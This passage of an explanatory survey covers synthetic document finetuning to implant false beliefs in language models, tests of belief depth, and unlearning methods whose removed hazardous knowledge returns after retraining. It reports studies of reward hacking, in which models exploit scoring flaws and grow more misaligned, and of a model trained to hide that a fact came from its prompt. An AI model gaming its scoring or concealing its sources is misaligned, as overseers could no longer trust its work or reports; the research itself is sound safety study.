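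A likely explanation is that next-token training favours whatever makes the text more predictable, and expecting the claim helps the model predict the document with or without a warning at the top. Telling the model to pretend that the claim was true prevented the belief in training conversations, but not in documents. When each conversation began with this instruction, the model stopped asserting the claim once the instruction was removed, probably because the training had changed how the model plays a role more than what it states in its own answers.

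Variety also matters, because it helps a model apply a claim beyond direct questions about it. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. With a single prompt, every document paraphrased the original description. A model trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at using the claim in related contexts. A model can learn to predict paraphrases by associating the claim with one kind of passage. If the claim also appears in recipes, oven manuals and safety rules, the model predicts the text better when it can use the claim in all of them.

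The model usually began to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Plausible claims needed fewer documents, and these could be repeated. For one of the least plausible claims, however, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones cut belief on open questions from 80% to 50%.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues studied whether a model merely repeats an implanted fact or treats it like the rest of its knowledge. They define belief depth as how closely the fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. To measure it, they test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally similarly to true statements.

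They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts fell into four classes:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
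| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

They compared SDF with two alternatives. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and they used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method that protects a sample of old keys, they split each description into single-sentence edits. The overall results were as follows:

| Measure | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
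|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | Strong, except for egregious facts | Weak | Strong, except for egregious facts |
| Resistance to challenge | Weak | Weak | Strong, except for some egregious facts |
| Resemblance to true statements, standard test | Strong, except for egregious facts | Weak | Strong, except for egregious facts |
| Resemblance to true statements, stricter test | Weak | Weak | Strong only for the most plausible facts |

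One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. After SDF, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They didn't ask for the baking temperature, but the right answer to each task depends on it. For instance, hotter ovens wear out sooner, which affects the maintenance budget. The model's code and estimates were consistent with the hotter temperature. Edited models usually missed this kind of consequence in tests such as RippleEdits.

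AlphaEdit did poorly partly because it needs each fact to have a compact subject and object, such as "France" and "Paris". "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is compact but doesn't identify the amendment, while a fuller sentence adds irrelevant detail to the key that AlphaEdit reads at the end of the subject. Adding more edits for each claim didn't help. The comparison shows that AlphaEdit is poor at implanting a detailed story, which is harder than the single-fact edits it was designed for.

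SDF and prompting gave different results on the second measure. In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%, then told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model went back to the true result, and the model edited with AlphaEdit also gave it. The SDF model repeated the false result and added that the vote had immediately triggered a six-week abortion ban. It kept to this account through a four-turn debate, inventing details to explain away the contradictions another model pointed out.

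More reasoning didn't help either. The researchers used SDF on Qwen3-32B, which can reason before answering, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it noted that the common advice for cakes was 350°F and still chose 450°F.

For the third measure, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones. After either prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false. Since prompted models abandon the same facts under pressure, passing this test is weak evidence of belief. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* similarly criticizes the earliest tests of SDF, arguing that a test doesn't measure belief if a line in the system prompt is enough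 to pass it. The post also reports an independent replication of the method, which used 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly and got results close to the original ones.

The stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers trained probes specifically to pick out the false facts, then tested them on facts left out of the probes' training. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed every false event after the cutoff and three of the five before it. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often, and the probes seem to have picked up traces of that style, so they may not have detected disbelief even when they caught a false fact.

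These results are encouraging for ordinary updates, such as a change of prime minister, because events after a model's cutoff belong to the easiest class. But the results for that class may overstate how well SDF works. The researchers chose surprising real events from after the cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted the claim that they hadn't happened. The original model already found many of those claims plausible.

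### Where the belief gives way

The model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity used this false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a passage that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. The real law must still have been in the weights, and the form of the question influenced which law the model used. Hossain and colleagues found something similar in models that had learned two names for one office.

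A document in the prompt can also override an implanted fact. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the model's belief in the false one dropped substantially. The original model was about as easily swayed by a search result that supported the falsehood, so the drop reflected a general tendency to trust retrieved text. That tendency could also interfere with true updates. For example, a model trained on Burnham's appointment might name Starmer again after retrieving an article from 2025.

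Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that models at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, often recalled an implanted fact when asked but ignored it during tasks. Writing documents closer to the task helped. For a test that involved rewriting TypeScript code, a general document about regulators preferring defensive programming might have no effect, while one about regulators' rules for TypeScript services could work. Dropping the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages also made the fact come up more readily. Slocum and colleagues had added both to stop the fact coming up where it didn't belong, so an editor has to trade use of the fact against locality.

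A model that learns a new fact doesn't always accept its consequences either. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to measure belief in smaller Llama 3 models after synthetic document finetuning (SDF). In the 3-billion-parameter model, false baking instructions raised the probability of the target claim by 0.53 and of related claims by 0.27. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probability of the target claim rose by 0.38, but that of related claims fell by 0.02. The larger model was better at leaving unrelated claims unchanged, but it also failed to update some claims that should have changed.

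*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the three measures. Jose and Stastny studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, but describing the hacking as acceptable in the training prompt largely prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described the hacking as acceptable.

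The model passed the usual tests for the belief. It described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debate and approved of its own hacks. But when the researchers trained it on coding problems it could cheat on, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. In a separate experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances did make the later model adopt those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association predictably, but that overriding an old one is harder. That fits the gravity result, and it means that a model can pass tests of belief depth while the old association still shapes what it learns next.

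*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that researchers can't assume a model believes a fact just because they used SDF to implant it. They have to check, as they would for any other belief, whether the model is playing a role or holds the belief only in some contexts.

### One model for any fact

SDF requires a new training run for every fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in a marked field of the prompt before the document. They wanted the model to learn to treat anything in that field as something it already knows. They could then insert a fact it had never seen in training.

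The training data also included true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the field with falsehood. Ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant field taught the model not to bring up the fact when it didn't matter.

The method worked better when trained on more facts. On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On estimates and questions about consequences, the model came close to models trained on each fact separately, except for events after its cutoff. It did worse when users pushed back. After a user had twice insisted that a fact was wrong, the model stood by the fact in 47% of conversations, far above the original model's 0.6% but below the rate for SDF on the individual fact.

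The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate vectors into likely words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. Just after reading a false fact, the original model averaged 0.534 such words and the trained model averaged 0.013. After a true fact, both averaged about 0.01. But the count also fell for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the training may have made the model less sceptical in general.

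The model often used a fact but attributed it to the prompt, which Sutradhar and Roger count as a failure. They added a round of reinforcement learning that penalised such attributions. These became less frequent, but the training may only have taught the model to hide where the fact came from. In a larger, 27-billion-parameter model, about 90% of answers followed the fact at the peak, but the share that did so without mentioning the prompt never exceeded 20%.

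This is a serious weakness for a safety test that depends on deceiving the model, but someone updating a prime minister's name can tolerate it, because an answer that cites the supplied information is still right. They can also replace Burnham with his successor by changing one line, whereas SDF would need new documents and another training run.

### The cost of depth

SDF can make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger took 25 models, each trained on documents about one false fact, and asked them whether various things were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability 0.938 higher for real things than for invented ones, such as a mineral called "orrenite". After SDF, the difference was 0.620. The models still recognised real things, but the difference shrank because the probability they gave to invented ones being real rose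 from 0.008 to 0.343. The difference was 0.842 for the model given its facts in the prompt.

The probe experiments on Llama 3 found similar damage. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the probabilities for obviously true and obviously false statements was 0.88. Training on a false fact reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78, while training on two sets of neutral or truthful conversations left it almost unchanged. But training on mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so false content can't be the only cause.

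SDF can also reduce a model's general ability. Højmark and Scheurer found that after SDF, gpt-oss-120b trailed off into gibberish in 2–10% of its answers, though Kimi K2.5 almost never did. Some of their models also scored lower on general benchmarks.

Most of these experiments trained a LoRA adapter, which can be tiny. Slocum and colleagues got strong results from a rank-one adapter by going through the documents ten times. An editor can remove the fact by detaching the adapter, which restores the original model exactly. But if the developer merges the adapter into the main weights and continues training, later changes build on the altered model, and subtracting the adapter no longer restores a working version of the old one.

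By then, the model has also learned many details related to the fact. A model trained on a false theory about stock traders and Fibonacci numbers cited the theory's invented discoverer, its invented brain scans and a fictional hedge fund when advising on a university curriculum. Correcting only the main claim would leave these details in the model. An editor would also have many more places to check, because the varied training documents made the claim useful in so many contexts.

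She could generate another 40,000 documents in which the original fact is true. But if SDF adds associations more easily than it breaks them, a second round might hide the false claim without removing it, and an unusual question could still bring it back.

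## Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning removes content without replacing it, which makes the result harder to verify. An editor who replaces Starmer with Burnham can check that the model names Burnham. A developer who removes a medical record, a novel or knowledge about biological weapons has to show that the content is gone, and a model can fail to produce content that its weights still hold.

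### What counts as forgotten

The developer first divides the data into a forget set, whose influence she wants to remove, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as before. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) defines the goal as a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set would achieve this exactly but is usually too expensive, so unlearning methods approximate it by fine-tuning.

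Under this definition, a model that has forgotten a novel should behave like one that never read it. It should still write fluently about the novel, guessing at the plot from the title and getting most of it wrong. A model that answers every question about the novel with "I don't know" or gibberish doesn't meet the definition, and its odd behaviour reveals that somebody removed something.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of removal. Behavioural suppression means the model stops producing the content in response to ordinary requests. Representation-level attenuation means the training has also weakened or distorted the model's internal vectors for the content. True forgetting means the model matches one retrained without the data it was meant to forget. None of the methods in their survey reached true forgetting.

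### Three benchmarks

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, lets researchers compare a model that has unlearned something with the ideal, a model that never learned it. It contains profiles of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of the authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore produce the ideal model by fine-tuning a second copy without the chosen authors, which takes little compute. A statistical test compares the two models' answers. Researchers count the forgetting as meaningful if the p-value is above 0.05, although this only shows that the test found no clear difference. TOFU is also easier than removing real knowledge in one respect, because the model learned each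 author from a few passes over 20 questions, while a real fact may appear in thousands of its training documents.

MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-way Evaluation) is the Harry Potter test that Shi's dissertation describes. It uses real books and news to check whether the model can still recite the text, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether its statistics reveal that the text was in the training data. The other three measures cover general ability, larger forget sets and repeated removal requests. This makes MUSE the most relevant of the three benchmarks to an author or a patient who wants material removed.

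The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests models for hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents about 4,000 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so these cover precursors to the dangerous knowledge, related topics and components of it. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

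A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't show that it could help build a weapon, which would also require combining many facts in the right order. To check that the public questions are a fair proxy, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. But WMDP provides no model retrained without the hazardous knowledge for comparison, so it can show that a model no longer gives the right answers, but not that the model resembles one that never learned them.

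### Gradient ascent

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make the passages in the forget set less likely instead of more likely. If π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to text y after prompt x, gradient ascent minimises

L_GA = E[log π_θ(y|x)]

where E is the average over the forget set. The hope is that this will reverse the original training. However, the original updates happened when the weights had quite different values, so running the same passages backwards takes the model somewhere new.

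Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability p. It computes p from a score for each token, and log p changes at a rate of 1 − p as the right token's score changes. In ordinary training, p approaches 1, so the rate falls towards zero and the updates fade. In gradient ascent, p approaches 0, so the rate rises towards 1 and the updates are strongest on passages the model has already forgotten. Log p can keep falling without limit, and because the model uses the same weights for every other subject, the whole model deteriorates.

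When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B, forgetting was best after the sixth update and then got drastically worse, because the model was becoming less like one retrained without those authors. They call this catastrophic collapse. A developer could try to stop at the right moment, but that moment varied between cases with no clear pattern.

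Gradient ascent also destroys general abilities in larger models. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. The model's score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, the level of guessing. But its MMLU score also fell, from 82.4% to 28.1%, and its school mathematics score fell from 85.8% to zero.

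A common remedy is to add a second loss term that rewards good predictions on the retain set. Another is to train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the updates fade as the model forgets. It adapts a method for training assistants on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats each passage in the forget set as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. Its loss is

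L_NPO = (2/β) E[log(1 + r^β)], where r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Here π_ref is the original model, so r is the passage's current probability as a share of its original probability. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each passage now has a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the two methods behave identically. With β = 1, once a passage's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, w is only about 0.02, and the passage has little further effect on training. A smaller β makes w fall more slowly, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

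On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed the statistical test for forgetting 10% of the authors while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With a heavier retain term, it passed even for 50% and 90%. The retain term was meant to protect other knowledge, but up to a point it also improved the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact, so the model gives a fluent answer with the wrong details, much as a retrained model would.

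The success did not carry over to knowledge from pretraining. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, NPO lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP biology score only from 83.2% to 76.4%, and its MMLU score also fell by 5 points. Much of the drop in the biology score may therefore come from general damage to the model.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, instead of directly lowering the probability of a text. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and keeps both fixed. If h(t) is the hidden state at token t and h₀(t) is its value in the original model, the loss is

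L_RMU = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The first term pushes every hidden state in the forget set towards the same point, c·u, where c sets the point's distance from the origin. The second term, weighted by α, keeps hidden states on other text where they were. When the model processes text about a hazardous subject, its later layers receive a vector that has little to do with that text, so they can't use it to retrieve an answer.

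In an early version of the method, called CUT, Li and colleagues chose the direction more deliberately. They gave the model prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", subtracted the expert prompt's hidden state from the novice prompt's, and pushed the model in the resulting direction. They used scientific papers and computer code as the forget set, not the WMDP questions, to test whether the removal extended beyond the training text.

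In Zephyr 7B, a small open model, CUT lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Simple classifiers trained on the model's hidden states did little better than guessing at the answers, which suggested that CUT had done more than stop the model from giving them. However, such classifiers can detect only some forms of stored information, so this didn't prove that the knowledge was gone.

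The researchers searched automatically for prompts that would make a model unlearned with RMU answer two hazardous questions, but the model produced gibberish. This is useful for safety, but a model that had never learned the subject would have written something coherent. RMU therefore aims to disturb the model's representations rather than make it truly forget.

### What ordinary training brings back

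Jin and colleagues tested whether knowledge stays removed after further training, which anyone can do once a model's weights are public. They applied nine unlearning methods to three recent open models, then trained each resulting model on 250 million tokens of general instructions and answers. They removed the life-science portions from this data and gave it to every model in the same order.

The table shows Qwen3.5's results on the biology questions. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. WGA and SatImp give different tokens different weights in the loss. PDU treats performance on the retain set as a constraint, gradient difference adds a retain term to gradient ascent, and CEU uses a different form of the prediction loss.

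| Method | MMLU after removal | WMDP-Bio after removal | WMDP-Bio after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 82.4% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU | 82.4% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| PDU | 78.2% | 47.8% | 81.8% |
| NPO | 77.4% | 76.4% | 76.0% |
| SimNPO | 77.2% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| SatImp | 80.6% | 80.4% | 82.7% |
| WGA | 80.7% | 80.9% | 82.7% |
| Gradient difference | 81.2% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| CEU | 81.0% | 81.2% | Model already broken |
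| Gradient ascent | 28.1% | 25.0% | Model already broken |

Only RMU and PDU removed much knowledge without breaking the model, and later training reversed most of the removal. RMU had lowered the score by 39.1 points, but after that training the score was only 4.9 points below its original level. The training used instructions with the life-science portions taken out, so the model is unlikely to have learned 34 points' worth of specialist biology from them. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, where RMU had made it inaccessible.

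The score just after removal was also a poor predictor of the score after further training. In Google's Gemma 4, gradient difference and RMU lowered the biology score from 78.9% to nearly the same level, 28.6% with gradient difference and 29.2% with RMU. After the same further training, the score rose to 77.4% with gradient difference and 60.8% with RMU.

The removal of cybersecurity knowledge lasted longer. RMU lowered Qwen3.5's score on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 27.5%, and ordinary training afterward raised it only to 40.6%. It isn't clear why the two subjects differ.

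Jin and colleagues ran this comparison to support their own method, REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts. With REX, Qwen3.5's biology score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. They tuned the settings of each competing method but used a single recipe for the later training, and another recipe might restore more or less of the knowledge.

These findings agree with earlier work. Doshi and Stickland reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on unrelated data could restore removed knowledge, and Deeb and Roger found the same year that deliberate retraining could recover more than 88% of it. The newer experiments show the same weakness in much stronger models, and under the kind of training that a company would do anyway.

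A company that keeps its weights private could remove the knowledge after all other training and repeat the removal with each update. That doesn't help with an open model, because its developer can't control what others do to it.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Removing a subject can also damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. Li and colleagues found that CUT left Zephyr's scores on college biology and computer science largely intact but greatly reduced its scores on introductory virology and computer security. These drops barely show in the MMLU average, since virology is only one of its 57 subjects.

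Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how the damage changes with distance from the removed subject. They extracted 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each one, using a model that turns articles into vectors. Claude then wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, which gave 352,961 different questions in all. For topics at distance d, the ripple effect is

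R(d) = average of (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after)

For influenza B, the closest articles are about other influenza viruses. Next come viral pneumonia, rhinoviruses, and then general medical topics such as herd immunity. After about the 500th article, the subjects are unrelated, such as lists of films. RippleEdits, the benchmark for edited facts, tests the logical consequences of an edit, whereas this measure also captures damage to subjects that merely resemble the removed one.

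All eight methods tested on Llama 3 8B reduced accuracy most on topics close to the removed subject, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered on more distant topics. The recovery was smooth with ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. Gradient difference and TAR, which trains a model to resist later tampering, caused steep losses that persisted even on distant topics. Earlier tests of the same models on MMLU had shown little harm.

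The pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM produced nearly the same curve in four model families, and RMU did so in the two where the researchers tried it. The result also depends on when training stops. Accuracy kept falling under RMU, but under ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered.

The models did far worse on the WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap, and it looks worrying for safety. They suggest that unlearning suppresses the exact questions used in training and leaves the ideas behind them mostly intact. But in the procedure Li and colleagues describe, the training data did not include the WMDP questions. Some of the gap may reflect how specialised the questions are, because experts wrote the WMDP ones about specialist matters and Claude wrote the RippleBench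 ones from encyclopedia articles.

Another flaw in the benchmark is that the right answer is C in 44.1% of its questions and A in only 10.2%. If unlearning damages a model so that it favours one letter, its score could rise or fall by a lot for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

### Attempts at more durable removal

Two papers from 2026 try to explain why removal is so easy to reverse, and use their explanations to build sturdier methods. One of them, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), finds that a model's internal vectors vary mostly along a few directions, because these carry features that many texts share. Unlearning mostly changes the vectors along these directions, and later training on similar material quickly changes them back.

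Using a simplified model of training, they estimate that the share of a change that later training reverses along direction k is roughly

1 − exp(−a σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and a is a constant. Suppose training continues until it has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would have reversed only about 3%. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that most of the change falls where later training is slow to reach it.

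They tested MCU on Llama 3.1 8B with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP block outputs to be perpendicular to their original values. They also combined it with an earlier method called CIR, which removes widely shared directions from each weight update. The last column gives the biology score after deliberate retraining on related material. The questions are about facts that the retraining didn't cover.

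| Method | MMLU | WMDP-Bio after removal | WMDP-Bio after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The best combination's final score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model kept nearly all of its general ability. Most of the improvement came from CIR, which cut the final score for MLP Breaking from 58.8% to 29.7% before MCU lowered it a little further. MCU made more difference when combined with RMU. On the cybersecurity questions, the best combination finished at 31.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model.

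Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, offer a different explanation. A model can lower the probability of an answer by weakening the parameters that promote it, or by turning other parameters into suppressors that cancel them out. Suppressors are easy to create, and later training easily disrupts them, which lets the old answer through again. For each parameter θ_i, the researchers estimate its contribution to the unwanted answer as

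A_i = θ_i · ∂log p / ∂θ_i

A positive value means that the parameter promotes the answer. The FDCU method largely confines its changes to such parameters, so that training has to weaken them. It also makes smaller changes to parameters that matter for general knowledge.

In Llama 3 8B, FDCU lowered the biology score to 31.9%, and retraining raised it only to 32.5%. After gradient ascent, the same retraining raised the score from 37.6% to 52.4%. CIR, from which FDCU borrows its unlearning loss, did almost as well, going from 32.4% to 33.4%. Better evidence for the theory comes from an experiment on refusing harmful requests, in which the researchers switched off the rule against suppressors. At first the model refused about as often as before, but after retraining its refusal rate fell to 81.2%, compared with 88.6% with the rule in place.

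These results are promising, but they don't show that either method would have survived the test by Jin and colleagues. The FDCU experiments retrained only a small LoRA adapter, while Jin and colleagues updated all the weights of models several times larger. The nine methods they tested also didn't include CIR, which contributes to the best results in both papers. Xiao and colleagues tested only whether retraining restored the knowledge, not whether, for example, clever prompts could. By their formula, retraining would eventually reverse changes along minor directions too, though they argue that it would have trouble rebuilding them reliably.

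### What a developer can promise

**Copyright.** A publisher's most visible complaint is that a model recites its books. Shankar and colleagues consider behavioural suppression enough here, since people testing for recitation usually see only the model's outputs. A company that runs its own model can also check those outputs for long matching passages. It can reasonably promise that users won't get the text, but not that the book no longer influences the model. Suppression also doesn't affect whether the company was entitled to train on the book.

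**Privacy.** A person's medical record may be hard to remove even though it is a small, well-defined forget set, because the person may object to anyone learning that it was in the training data at all. Shankar and colleagues put private data at the middle level, where distorting the model's representations counts as an adequate defence. That seems too lenient, because the distortion may itself reveal that the record was there. Shi's stricter standard allows no such traces, and almost every method failed it. Zhang and colleagues cite European and Californian laws that give people rights to have their data deleted as a main reason for research on unlearning. For now, a developer can suppress the record in the current model and leave it out of the next one, but only leaving it out is certain to remove its influence.

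The protection gained by unlearning hazardous knowledge depends on who has the model's weights. If the company keeps them, unlearning is useful because a user who gets past the model's refusals may still not get a usable answer. Li and colleagues propose giving the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the original. They warn that removing cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

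If a model's weights are public, the removal has to survive any training that anyone chooses to do, and the standard methods failed even under training that wasn't meant to reverse them. True forgetting might not be enough either. Rinberg and colleagues cite a warning by Barez and co-workers that models can rebuild a removed capability from harmless pieces of knowledge. A model retrained without any dangerous papers would meet the definition of forgetting exactly, but it might still infer some of what those papers contained from ordinary biology.

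## Training models with removable parts

Training spreads what a model learns about virology through weights that it also uses for everything else, which makes the subject hard to unlearn afterward. A developer who knows before training that she may want to remove it can instead leave virology papers out of the training data, or train on them in a way that collects the knowledge in a chosen set of weights, which she can delete later.

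### Filtering as the standard to beat

Researchers usually treat data filtering as the gold standard for removal, because it leaves nothing in the weights for later fine-tuning to bring back. But every version of the model needs its own training run. A company that wanted to offer virologists a model with virology, and everyone else a model without it, would have to pay for two training runs.

Filtering also depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it as a filter removed more than 8% of the training data. A more lenient filter would keep more useful text but let more hazardous text through.

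### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed training on all the data while controlling which weights learn from which part of it. The whole network still makes each prediction. When the training algorithm then works backwards from the error to adjust the weights, a mask blocks some of the paths. In code, this means replacing an activation a with

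m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The result equals a whether m is 0 or 1, so the prediction is the same. With m = 0, though, the error can't reach the weights that produced a.

A model with only two weights shows why blocking gradients helps. Suppose its output is w₁ + w₂, both weights start at 0, and the right output for a virology paper is 1. Ordinary training raises the weights equally until each is 0.5, so deleting w₂ removes only half of what the model learned. If the developer blocks the gradient to w₁, then w₂ rises to 1 and w₁ stays at 0, so deleting w₂ removes everything the model learned from the paper.

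In one experiment, Cloud and co-workers trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient pass through only the first number in the vectors of layers 6 to 18. After training, this number represented California, but also Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and other related words whose gradients they had not restricted. Adding a constant to it made the model write about California.

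To test removal, Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to a small model trained on children's stories and routed text from stories about forests and trees to those neurons. They then deleted the neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed the subject better than filtering the training data did. They call the effect behind both results absorption. Once labelled examples have made a part of the network specialise, related unlabelled examples tend to change the same part.

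### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and co-workers developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In every layer, they reserve a few MLP neurons and one attention head for the forget set. They sort the training data into three groups, with anything the classifier is unsure about left unlabelled:

| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
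| Labelled as forget | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as retain | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The developer switches off the reserved weights when training on retain text, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The original method masks gradients at the activations, which also blocks the error signal to earlier layers. The masking is also incomplete, because training can still change a masked neuron's column in W_out. SGTM computes every gradient normally, then sets the unwanted ones to zero just before the update.

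### Why unlabelled text ends up in the right place

Suppose the developer of the two-weight model has labelled only half of her virology papers. The labelled papers change only w₂, and the unlabelled ones change both weights equally, so w₂ changes twice as much as w₁. Training stops when w₂ is 2/3 and w₁ is 1/3, so deleting w₂ removes two-thirds of the knowledge. If she had instead used the same labels to filter out papers before training, the model would have learned the subject in full from the unlabelled ones.

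Real networks have a further advantage because the update to a neuron's value vector is proportional to how strongly the neuron fires. Once the reserved neurons respond to virology, they also fire strongly on an unlabelled virology paper and learn more from it than neurons that hardly respond.

Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They ran new stories through the trained model without masks and measured the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories mostly affected the reserved weights, and English stories mostly affected the others. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the unreserved weights received gradients of similar size from both languages. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

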